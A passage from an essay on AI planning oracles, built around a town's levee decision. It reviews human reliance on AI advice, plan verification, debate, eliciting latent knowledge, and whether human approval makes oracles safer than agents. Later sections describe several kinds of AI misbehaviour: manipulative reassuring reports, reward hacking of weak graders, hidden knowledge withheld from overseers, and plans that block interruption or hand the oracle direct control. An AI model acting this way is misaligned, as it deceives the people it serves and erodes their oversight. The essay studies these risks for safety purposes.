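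Changing the content looks more promising. An oracle could describe every plan over the same time horizon and with the same comparisons, give the chance of success next to the chance of failure, and list everyone the plan would harm. The levee report would then include the average return, the 70% chance of a net loss and the damage to the village. A fixed format gives the oracle less choice over what to include, although someone still has to design the format. Conlon and Schwardmann found an encouraging link between opposing arguments and less extreme choices, but they didn't assign those arguments at random, and none of these experiments tests a fixed format for plans.

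Developers could also test directly how a report affects readers. They could show the favourable levee report to a hundred people, ask which plan they would choose, then show them the full list of estimates and ask again. If forty change their minds, the report has misled them about something that mattered, even though a fact-checker would find no error in it. The test readers should resemble the oracle's users and have about as much time. Developers shouldn't rely on reading a few reports themselves because, as Wen and colleagues note, a report that misleads users can mislead developers too.

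## What people do with a recommended plan

Even with an accurate, balanced report, a council can adopt a bad plan (over-reliance) or reject a good one (under-reliance). According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how experiments measure these mistakes, users must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference to avoid both. A user who approves every plan avoids under-reliance but over-relies whenever the oracle is wrong.

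### When approval helps

Suppose an oracle recommends 100 plans, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. The user reads every report but can't tell the two kinds apart, and rejects 10% of each:

| | Good plans | Bad plans |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 72 | 18 |
| Rejected | 8 | 2 |

The 18 bad plans in the top row are cases of over-reliance, and the 8 good plans in the bottom row are cases of under-reliance. One in five of the approved plans is bad, the same share as among all the plans before review. The user stopped two bad plans after months of meetings, but cancelling ten plans at random would on average have stopped just as many.

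Suppose a good plan brings the town 10 million, a bad one loses it 20 million, and a rejected plan brings nothing. Stopping two bad plans saves 40 million and stopping eight good ones gives up 80 million, so this user's review costs the town 40 million before we count the delay. A better judge might reject 60% of the bad plans and still only 10% of the good ones. That saves 240 million and gives up 80 million, a net gain of 160 million, so the review is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.6 million per plan.

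If *g* is the share of plans that are good, *B* the gain from a good plan and *L* the loss from a bad one, review helps only if

P(reject | bad) / P(reject | good) > *gB* / ((1 − *g*)*L*).

In the example the right-hand side is 800/400 = 2, so the user must be more than twice as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one. The cost of delay raises the bar further. (If the right-hand side is below 1, the average plan does more harm than good, and a user who can't tell them apart should reject them all.)

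The better the oracle, the better the user must be at telling bad plans from good ones for an approval step to help. When 99 plans in 100 are good, the user has to be about 50 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one, because there are so many more good plans to reject by mistake. If the one bad plan would lose 500 million instead of 20 million, the ratio falls to about two. Requiring approval of a very good oracle's plans is therefore worthwhile mainly where a mistake would be disastrous, and only if the user can recognise the disaster in advance.

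### Following more often is not judging better

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which an AI adviser was right 75% of the time. People who saw only its overall advice either followed it when it was right or overrode it when it was wrong in 61.8% of trials. Separate advice for each kind of data raised this to 63.1%, explanations to 63.9%, and the two together to 66.9%.

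That looks like better judgement, but the groups differed in how often they followed the advice, and not in how well they told good advice from bad. Someone who follows this adviser at random a fraction *f* of the time will score

0.75*f* + 0.25(1 − *f*) = 0.25 + 0.5*f*.

Such a person could get the whole improvement by following 84% of the advice instead of 74%. Someone who followed all of it would have scored 75%, more than any of the four groups. If the adviser had been right only 40% of the time, raising the share followed from 74% to 84% would have lowered the score by about two points.

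Wrong advice can mislead even experienced people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Those figures cover only the cases with wrong suggestions. If wrong suggestions reduce accuracy by 45 points and one suggestion in ten is wrong, they lower overall accuracy by 4.5 points. Correct suggestions must then raise accuracy by 5 points in the remaining cases to offset that loss.

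The same synthesis cites an older experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. So a better oracle may weaken the user's judgement while raising the standard that judgement has to meet. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people answering medical questions checked facts less and did worse when they had an AI to consult. It also cites users who made the opposite mistake and resisted predictions from models much more accurate than people.

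### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, the combination scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone or AI alone.

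The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, it did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). One research group used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
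| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The people judging hotel reviews presumably couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were simple classifiers, so the result might not hold for language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone. The confidence intervals of the old and new estimates overlap a good deal, so there is no sign that teams have become better or worse.

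Experiments vary widely around these averages, and some human-AI teams do well. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, yet people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which got only 39% alone, improved people's results. The pattern of answers didn't fit people simply copying the model. GPT-4o is now an old model, though, and the 2024 results suggest that people find it harder to add anything as the AI's advantage over them grows.

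A user who approves every plan from a planning oracle is the counterpart of "AI alone" in the experiments. The results suggest that this user would often score higher than one who thinks about each plan, at least on the researchers' measure. A council may still have reason to think about its plans, because the oracle's measure of a good plan may leave out something the town cares about, such as the village across the river.

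### Overruling a better diagnostician

In medicine, the gap between user and adviser can be large. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model simulate a panel of doctors. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test, in which the system gets a short summary of a case and, turn by turn, asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, answers from the full case record, and a third judges the diagnosis.

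Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and the internet and 22% without, according to a Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On cases from emergency admissions, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%. The system also reached its diagnoses at lower cost, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026).

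The study compared the system with physicians working without it. To see what might happen if a physician received its diagnosis and had the last word, assume that the two make mistakes independently:

| Cases | Only the system is right | Only the physician is right |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal* | 53% | 6% |
| Emergency admissions | 42% | 9% |

A physician who always knew whether to trust the system or their own judgment would raise accuracy on the journal cases from 83% to 89%. Correctly overruling the system in half of the 6% of cases where only the physician is right would add three points. But wrongly overruling it in just 6% of the cases where only the system is right would cancel that gain. The cases the system gets wrong are probably hard for the physician too, which leaves even fewer chances to correct it.

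A physician can still be right to overrule the system when they have information the system lacks, and the simulated cases leave out much of that information. They have no patient who might look worse than the chart suggests or forget to mention a drug. If someone orders a test that isn't in the record, the gatekeeper generates a realistic but made-up result. The journal's cases are also deliberately unusual, so a system that readily proposes rare diseases will do well on them but might send ordinary patients for needless tests. The emergency cases partly address this concern.

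The choice of doctors for comparison also favors the system. 박 reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams, while the study used internists and general practitioners. The test also ends with a diagnosis, whereas a planning oracle would have to recommend a treatment and estimate its effect on the patient. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey made a related point about an earlier study in *Science*, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He said the model had given second opinions on diagnoses, which is different from making decisions in real time or managing patients. Microsoft will next test whether its tool can help sort patients in the emergency department of a Boston hospital.

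### Probabilities, explanations and several plans

In the 2024 review, showing users the AI's confidence made no significant difference to team performance. A probability should in principle help users decide which advice to check, but not if it is as uninformative as the models' confidence ratings in *SciPredict*.

The findings on explanations seem to conflict. The 2024 review found no significant effect, while the 2026 analysis found that AI helped people more when it explained itself. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) may reconcile them. It describes experiments in which explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether correct or incorrect. When the AI is usually right, relying on it more will raise people's scores above what they achieve unaided, even if their judgement doesn't improve. Citing sources worked better and went with less over-reliance.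 Over-reliance was also lower when a wrong explanation contained inconsistencies, so smoothing these over would remove one of the few warnings readers get.

Whether users learn how things turned out may matter more than the explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the papers in the 2024 review. Explanations were associated with teams that outperformed both the human and the AI alone when participants got feedback on outcomes, and with teams that did not when they got no feedback. Other differences between the studies could explain this result. A council choosing a levee is closer to the studies without feedback, because it may wait decades to learn the outcome.

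None of these experiments compares a single figure with a range, or one plan with several, so we have to infer the effects from the decision the council faces. If the council refuses any plan with more than a 3% chance of failing, an estimate of 5% rules out the levee. If the estimate is instead between 2% and 12%, the council can see that drilling into the ground might settle whether the levee meets the limit. A range also allows the mayor to quote the 2% while the opposition quotes the 12%.

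Listing several plans reduces the loss when people wrongly reject a good one. If the oracle offers only the levee, a council that wrongly rejects it loses a net benefit of 18 million. If the report also lists the buyouts, worth 14 million, the council can choose those instead and lose only 4 million. But the council must then judge more plans, and the extra ones may be bad.

### What would a rational user have done?

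Many experiments on reliance on AI can't show that participants made a mistake. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those studies gave any group of participants enough information to work out the best decision.

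One of their examples is a study in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns 0.5 points if the flight is on time and loses 1 point if it is late. Not booking loses 0.5 points if the flight is on time and earns 0.8 if it is late. If *q* is the chance of a delay, the expected scores are

book: 0.5 − 1.5*q*

don't book: −0.5 + 1.3*q*,

so people should book only if *q* is below about 36%.

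Now suppose the AI predicts a delay, and participants know that it correctly predicts 80% of late flights and 80% of on-time flights. If 10 flights in 100 are late, the AI flags 8 of those and 18 of the 90 that are on time. Then 8 of the 26 flagged flights (31%) will be late, so the best decision is to book despite the warning. If half of all flights are late, a flagged flight has an 80% chance of delay and the best decision is not to book. Researchers therefore can't call either choice irrational if they don't tell participants how common delays are.

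Scoring people's decisions by what happened afterward causes a similar problem. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a 60% chance of rain makes a sensible decision even if the day stays dry. A council that won't accept more than a 3% risk isn't under-relying on the oracle when it rejects a levee with a 5% risk, even if the levee would have held.

When participants have enough information, Hullman and colleagues can distinguish four reasons for lost points. Participants may start with wrong beliefs about how common failures are, misread the report, change their beliefs by too much or too little, or choose badly given their new beliefs. A clearer table would correct a misreading, but it wouldn't help a council that understands the risk and still picks the wrong plan.

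The criticism weakens claims about why people go wrong more than it weakens the measurements. People who judged hotel reviews with an AI's help were right less often than the AI was, and that result doesn't depend on what a rational person would have done with the same information. But they might have done better if they had known more about when the AI was reliable.

### Slower effects

Most experiments last about an hour, while a town might consult an oracle for decades. As Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, the estimates in *AutoAnalysis* don't establish how working with AI affects learning or people's skills over time.

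In the approval example, an engineer who catches 60% of bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones saves the town 160 million over 100 plans. If the engineer loses skill after years of signing off other people's calculations and catches only 20% of the bad plans, the saving drops to zero. The town might not notice, because most approved plans would still turn out well. It could ask engineers to make their own estimates for some plans before seeing the oracle's figures, which would keep them in practice and show how much skill remains.

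Another slow effect comes from many users receiving the same advice. If 100 towns each hire their own engineer, and each design has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, about five towns will get a flawed levee, and almost certainly no more than twenty. If all 100 use one oracle whose method has a 5% chance of containing the flaw, the expected number is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 levees are flawed. A national government might be able to rescue five flooded towns, but not 100. A council that checked with its neighbours would also find that they agreed, even if the advice was flawed, because they had all used the same oracle.

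Advice can be correct for each recipient but bad for the group. Suppose ten towns along a river are each considering a levee that would bring the town a net benefit of 18 million but cause 5 million of damage in every town downstream. Each town gains by building, whatever the others do. If all ten build, they gain 180 million but cause 225 million of damage downstream, leaving them 45 million worse off in total. An oracle that advised all ten could calculate this total, but only if someone asked it about the whole river.

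## Checking a plan before anyone acts on it

Some plans are too complex for their users to verify. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* gives the example of an oracle that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer. People can't check for themselves whether the protein will fold as the oracle predicts. Requiring understandable plans doesn't solve this, because it also rewards explanations that are simple but wrong. For example, a council can easily follow the explanation that a levee will stand a metre above the highest flood on record. The levee may be that high and still fail because it rests on sand and the river will wash it out from below.

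Users can check some of an oracle's claims without following its reasoning. If the oracle proposes a protein to cure cancer, for example, a laboratory can make the protein and measure its shape. But doctors can only learn whether it cures cancer by giving it to patients and waiting.

### Splitting a plan into claims

The levee report also mixes claims that the council can check now with forecasts that only time can settle:

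| Claim | How to check it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The levee halves the thirty-year flood risk, given the yearly risks | Redo the calculation | Minutes |
| A contractor will build it for 12 million | Ask for a fixed-price offer | Weeks |
| No sand lies under the route | Drill | Weeks |
| The town will pay for upkeep every year | Read each year's budget | Decades |
| The levee has a 5% chance of failing within thirty years | Compare many similar levees | Decades |

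One levee can't settle the last claim even after thirty years, because a levee with a 20% risk would probably hold too.

The council can ask the oracle to list every claim its recommendation depends on, then check first those that would change the decision if they were false. Checking at random misses too many false claims. If one of a plan's 200 claims is false, checking 20 at random gives only a 10% chance of finding it.

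Splitting also helps when two advisers disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which models reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. The method raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

A plan can be bad even if every claim supporting it is true, because the claims may rest on different assumptions. For example, the price might be based on clay from a nearby pit, while the failure estimate is based on better clay from elsewhere.

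### Testing whether the probabilities agree

The council can't wait thirty years to test the 5%, but it can check whether the figure fits the oracle's other estimates. Suppose it asks four questions in separate conversations, so that the oracle can't adjust one answer to match another. The oracle gives the levee a 5% chance of failing. It also gives a 30% chance of sand under the route, a 24% chance of failure if there is sand, and a 2% chance if there isn't. The last three answers imply an overall chance of

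0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 2% = 8.6%.

At least one of the four answers must be wrong.

The town's two figures differ by 0.58 in log-odds. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran this kind of test on seven models, using questions with known answers. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, both less than two percentage points, but 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. However, the two best models had only a handful of gaps above 0.5.

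A gap between a model's direct answer and the figure calculated from the parts doesn't show which number is wrong. The direct answer was wrong more often for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the calculated figure was usually worse for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Haiku. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly changed with the wording of the question, so averaging answers to several wordings would shrink them, but many of Gemini's gaps persisted when the question was reworded.

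The models did well on calculations from complete tables, including a few that required P(Y | do(X)), so a current model could probably correct the misleading records of the 1,000 towns if someone gave it the table. But the test always supplied the confounder, so it doesn't show whether a model would request missing data on which towns were exposed.

Another simple test is to vary the plan and check whether the estimates change in the right direction. For example, raising a wall should never increase the estimated chance that the river will flow over it. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five models put 28% to 33% of such "dose-response" comparisons in the wrong order, although they rarely rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Newer models may do better.

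An oracle can pass these tests and still be wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out that answering 50% to every question satisfies several of their ten rules. Across the forecasters they tested, consistency on conditional probabilities correlated with accuracy at up to 0.92, but consistency on some other rules barely correlated with it. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy a rule didn't reliably make them more accurate.

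In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success by training a small model to read a set of related forecasts, along with the reasoning for each, and revise them. The model removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when it wasn't given the reasoning. A language model without this training made the forecasts perfectly consistent but worsened the score by 4%. Likewise, the council could make its numbers agree by changing 5% to 8.6%, but it would learn more by drilling to check for sand.

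### Asking another model to attack the plan

A council that consults one oracle hears only one side. Researchers call this consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and a less knowledgeable judge decides whether to accept it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a safety method, in which two models argue for opposing answers. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges do worse with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many human judges made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

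Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. They then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single advocate produced no improvement. The gain is useful, but the final accuracy is modest, since random guessing would be right half the time. Groups that combined their judgements by weighted voting did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

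Letting a weaker model make the decision is riskier. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

A single critique may help about as much as a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models judged answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The first critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings that didn't improve, judges did less checking once they had a critic.

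Developers can also use critics during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the grader. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the grader accepted. When a critic was rewarded for persuading the grader that the solution was wrong, the grader stayed reliable for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers.

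The critic can also exploit the grader. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the grader favoured longer critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a complicated objection.

A debate can be judged before the plan's outcome is known, unlike zero-sum scoring. But most of the evidence on debate comes from questions with known answers, and a levee's thirty-year risk has no known answer to check against. A critic may also share the oracle's mistakes, especially if it is a copy of the same model. The council would do better to use a model from another developer and an engineer who has seen the site as critics.

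### When the oracle knows something it doesn't report

The oracle may have information about a plan that no outside critic could find. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ask how to get a model to reveal such information.

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a vault that guards a diamond. One model predicts what the cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a planner searches for a sequence whose predicted pictures look good. One sequence keeps the diamond safe. Another produces identical pictures by letting a thief take the diamond and place a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. The model may still represent the theft internally, because it had to work out what would happen in the room to predict the pictures.

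The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter" that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", with people rewarding the answers they can confirm. Two kinds of reporter would receive full reward: a direct translator, which reports what the model represents, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the pictures. Their answers differ only when the pictures would fool a person, and in those cases people can't supply the right answer for training.

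Adding cameras doesn't solve the problem, since a cleverer plan could produce misleading footage on all of them. Penalizing complicated reporters might favour the direct translator, but if the model's picture of the world is more complicated than a person's, a reporter that simulates the person could be simpler than one that translates the model's picture.

Suppose an oracle trained on inspection reports recommends covering a levee with concrete. Water will seep through behind the concrete, where inspectors can't see it. The oracle may represent this seepage, which helps it predict a later collapse. But if its training rewarded answers that inspectors believed, it may still answer that the levee will stay sound.

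The Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Nobody has a general solution, but researchers have tested partial ones on language models.

The simplest check is to ask the model again. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers had trained them to suppress certain facts. When asked to classify their own answers, the models identified false ones nearly as well as a model without that training. Other prompts and some further training made them more truthful, but no method removed every falsehood.

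Another approach is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect deception that a model doesn't put into words. In one test, the researchers chose questions that the model had answered the same way all ten times, then gave it a hint that made it change its answer. Nothing in the transcript showed that the new answer contradicted its earlier ones.

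*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that lie detectors can fail when a model plays a character who contradicts the model's usual answers. The reporter problem also arises for probes fitted only on honest answers. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), such a probe may be detecting either the truth or whatever the model outputs, because the two are always the same in its training data.

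*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this tool and two others helped predict how a model's behaviour would change if its prompt changed. None did better than reading the transcript alone. Predicting such changes is a different task from finding hidden knowledge about a plan, but the result suggests that these descriptions aren't yet a dependable way to learn why a model recommends something.

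*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good its oversight is, then asking the deployed model for the answer an ideal evaluator would reward. The method depends on the model generalizing correctly to an evaluator better than any used in training.

### Trying a small part first

In a trial run, the user carries out a small, reversible part of the plan and compares the result with the oracle's forecast. The council might pay three upstream farmers to let their fields flood for one winter. It would learn whether they agree, what they charge and how long the water stays, and could end the trial after that winter.

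Short trials reveal little about rare failures. Suppose a set of pumps is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% yearly risk of failing. After a year without a failure, the chance that it is the safer kind is still only

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

A small trial can miss effects that appear only at full scale. Fifty metres of levee won't push high water onto the village, though the full levee could, and the three most willing farmers will probably charge less than the next thirty.

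### Keeping a record of past estimates

Before each decision, the council should record the estimates for every plan, including the plans it rejects, along with the alternative each plan was compared with, the time horizon and the date. Later it can add the results and check the oracle's calibration.

Most of the results will come from plans the oracle recommended, so people can miss serious mistakes in its estimates for the plans it advised against. Suppose an oracle gives 100 plans a 5% chance of failing and another 100 a 40% chance. Towns carry out only the first group, and five fail, so the oracle looks perfectly calibrated. If only 10% of the second group would have failed, the towns have given up 90 plans that would have worked, without ever finding out.

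Selection can also make a reasonable forecaster look bad, because top-ranked plans tend to fall short of their estimates. In the earlier example with 20 candidate plans, the right correction is to halve each estimate. Subtracting the average shortfall from every future estimate would be a mistake, because a plan with an estimate of zero is worth zero on average and needs no correction.

To test the oracle's estimates, a regional government that funds many schemes could carry out ten of the rejected plans, chosen by lottery from those whose failure would do little harm. About four should fail if the estimated 40% chance of failure is right, and about one if the true chance is 10%. A single town can instead score the oracle's forecasts of things the town's decision doesn't affect, such as next winter's highest river level or the price of steel. Poor forecasts of these would be a reason to doubt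 the oracle's forecasts about levees, though good ones wouldn't guarantee that its levee forecasts are good too.

### A complete check of the levee

Suppose the oracle recommends the riverbank levee and estimates that it will cost 12 million, avoid 30 million in damage and have a 5% chance of failing within thirty years. The council first checks the arithmetic, which is correct because halving a 60% chance of a flood that costs 100 million avoids 30 million in damage on average.

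The cost estimate is less reliable. The ten comparable levees from the earlier example cost 1.37 times their early estimates on average, so the council should expect to pay 16.4 million.

Next, the council asks the four questions about sand and finds the mismatch between 5% and 8.6%. It pays for drilling, which finds sand. By the oracle's own estimate, the levee now has a 24% chance of failing, which reduces the avoided damage to about 16 million. Engineers propose a cut-off wall, a barrier sunk into the ground to stop water seeping under the levee. The wall adds 2 million to the early estimate and should lower the chance of failure to 2%.

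The council then uses another developer's model to generate the most serious objection to the plan in 150 words. The objection is that the levee would flood the village across the river. The engineers confirm 5 million of damage with a simulation. A levee set further back would avoid that damage, and its early estimate is 14 million, the same as for the riverbank levee with a cut-off wall. Drilling along the second route finds no sand, so the council uses the same 2% chance of failure.

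| Plan | Expected cost | Damage avoided in town | Damage to village | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverbank levee, as first reported | 12 | 30 | Not counted | 18 |
| Riverbank levee on sand | 16.4 | 16 | 5 | −5.4 |
| Riverbank levee with cut-off wall | 19.2 | 32.4 | 5 | 8.2 |
| Levee set further back | 19.2 | 32.4 | 0 | 13.2 |

In a new conversation, the council asks the oracle whether its report left out anything that would change the council's choice. The council follows up any problem the oracle mentions, but treats a "no" as weak evidence that nothing was left out. The town can't test the whole levee in advance, but it can build a short section first to test the price and the ground. The council also records the forecasts for all four plans.

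The estimate still depends on a 2% yearly risk of the river flooding the town. Fifty years of records contain one such flood. The chance of seeing exactly one is 37% if the yearly risk is 2%, but it is still 31% if the risk is 1% and 27% if it is 4%. At 1%, the levee would prevent only about 18 million of damage, slightly less than its expected cost. Before signing a contract, the council should look for older flood marks and records from towns upstream.

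## Whether human approval makes the system safer than an agent

The plainest difference between a planning oracle and an agent is that people can refuse the oracle's plan before anyone carries it out. The town council had time to drill for sand because nobody would build the levee until the council signed a contract. An agent with access to the town's bank account might have hired the builders first. People have argued since 2012 about how much safety this chance to refuse adds.

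### A planner with no drive of its own

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts part of a 2012 essay in which Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. But he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery, because a program that scores and displays options has nothing to gain from the user's choice. He called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something. He also thought tools could make agents safer, since designers could use a tool to test a goal before giving it to an agent.

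This argument fits his short program better than it fits a language model whose training rewarded answers that people liked. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives a version that depends on what the advice is optimized for. Suppose the levee is worth 18 million to the town, and the council will accept it with 40% probability after a frank report and 70% after a reassuring one. An oracle optimized for results can expect 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 million from the frank report and 0.7 × 18 = 12.6 million from the reassuring one, so it does better with the reassuring one. If its designers instead optimize for the result given that the council accepts, both reports score 18 million, and the oracle gains nothing by manipulating the council.

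Designers have to choose the score carefully, because averaging results only over the towns that accept a plan can reward the oracle for frightening off towns that would benefit. Say the levee would bring 18 million to each of half the towns in a region and 6 million to each of the others. The oracle scores 12 million if they all build, but 18 million if it frightens off the second half. The score has to measure what would happen if somebody made each town build, which is the interventional probability again.

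Drexler also argues that good plans don't require a single all-purpose agent. A town could use one service to discuss what it wants, another to turn that into technical requirements, and a third to generate and test designs. Developers would select each service for how well it does its own job. Drexler expects this selection to remove activity unrelated to the job, because it would waste computing power. No service would have the job of bringing about some state of the world.

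People mostly ask one general model to do everything instead of dividing the work among specialized services, though a town could still give separate jobs to separate copies of the model. Dividing the work can create gaps. If one service tracks the height of the river and another tracks the price of clay, perhaps no service checks the effects on the village across the river. Drexler would add services that look for such effects and report them to users and regulators.

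### What the chance to refuse leaves unsolved

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky thought that having an AI print a plan instead of carrying it out changed very little of the system's design. He compared Karnofsky's position to supposing that someone who optimizes sales for an orange company couldn't do the same for a banana company. An agent and a planning oracle both need a model of the world and must identify the user within it. He conceded that a planner that can't rewrite its own code avoids one set of problems. He had also tried to work out what people gain by having a human approve plans, but admitted that he had made little progress in stating it precisely.

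A commenter on the repost made the point with a joke in which a user asks for peace on earth, the program displays its best plan and invites the user to press Enter, and two years later only crickets and sunshine are left.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that a sufficiently powerful search for a plan that meets some criterion may return one that begins by acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who could interrupt the plan. This can happen even if nobody gives the search a desire for power, because interruptions make most plans less likely to succeed, so plans that prevent them score well.

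A much milder case could occur in an ordinary town. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next council abandons the levee after the town has spent the 12 million. The plan is then worth

0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 12 = 12 million.

A contract with heavy penalties for cancelling might cut that chance to 5%, which raises the value to 16.5 million if we ignore the penalties. An oracle that ranks plans by expected benefit will therefore favour the contract, even if its report is honest and it has no stake in whether the council accepts. The present council can refuse the penalty clause if it notices the clause and understands its effect, but if it accepts, the next council will lose much of its freedom to change course.

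*Tools want to become agents* describes another plan that an oracle could rank first for ordinary reasons: giving the oracle direct control. The best plans make good use of the user's resources, which include the AI itself. An oracle asked about floods might correctly calculate that the town would do best to let it operate the pumps and gates directly. If the council accepted this plan, the oracle would no longer need the council's approval before acting.

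Bostrom concluded that if a tool needs such powerful internal planning, it would be better to design it as an agent from the start, because programmers could then see more easily which criteria determine its output. That seems too quick, because writing down the criteria is useful in either design, but the town can decline the penalty clause only if the system stops before signing.

### Is an oracle that people always obey an agent?

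In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that an oracle that interacts with a persistent world is already an agent, with text as its only kind of action. They point out that such an oracle could gain by getting users to ask questions with more predictable answers, in addition to the familiar incentive to make the world itself more predictable. If the town also carries out every recommendation, the oracle in effect acts through the council.

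A town that follows its oracle's plans does behave, together with the oracle, like an agent, but the oracle may still lack the property that makes agents worrying, which is that their outputs are selected to bring about a result. Outputs can have large effects without being selected for them. A tide table affects what thousands of sailors do, and most of them follow it without question, but nobody chose its figures to send ships anywhere. Defenders of Scientist AI, the design for a predictor with no stake in events, make the same argument about oracles.

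Researchers could test for this difference by telling the oracle that one town's council rejects any plan with more than a 3% chance of failing, and that another town's council ignores risk. The levee has a 5% chance of failing in both towns. If the oracle reports 2% to the first council and 5% to the second, it has chosen the figure for its effect on the reader. Current models might well fail some version of this test, since they tend to raise more arguments for whatever the user already favours. But that tendency probably comes from training on approval, and doesn't show that a model is trying to get a particular levee built.

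A system that only makes suggestions can still be selected for its effects. Branwen cites a 2019 talk about YouTube, which had used a system that predicted the next video a person would watch, then replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for later effects. Viewers still chose every video themselves, but the lead author said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state".

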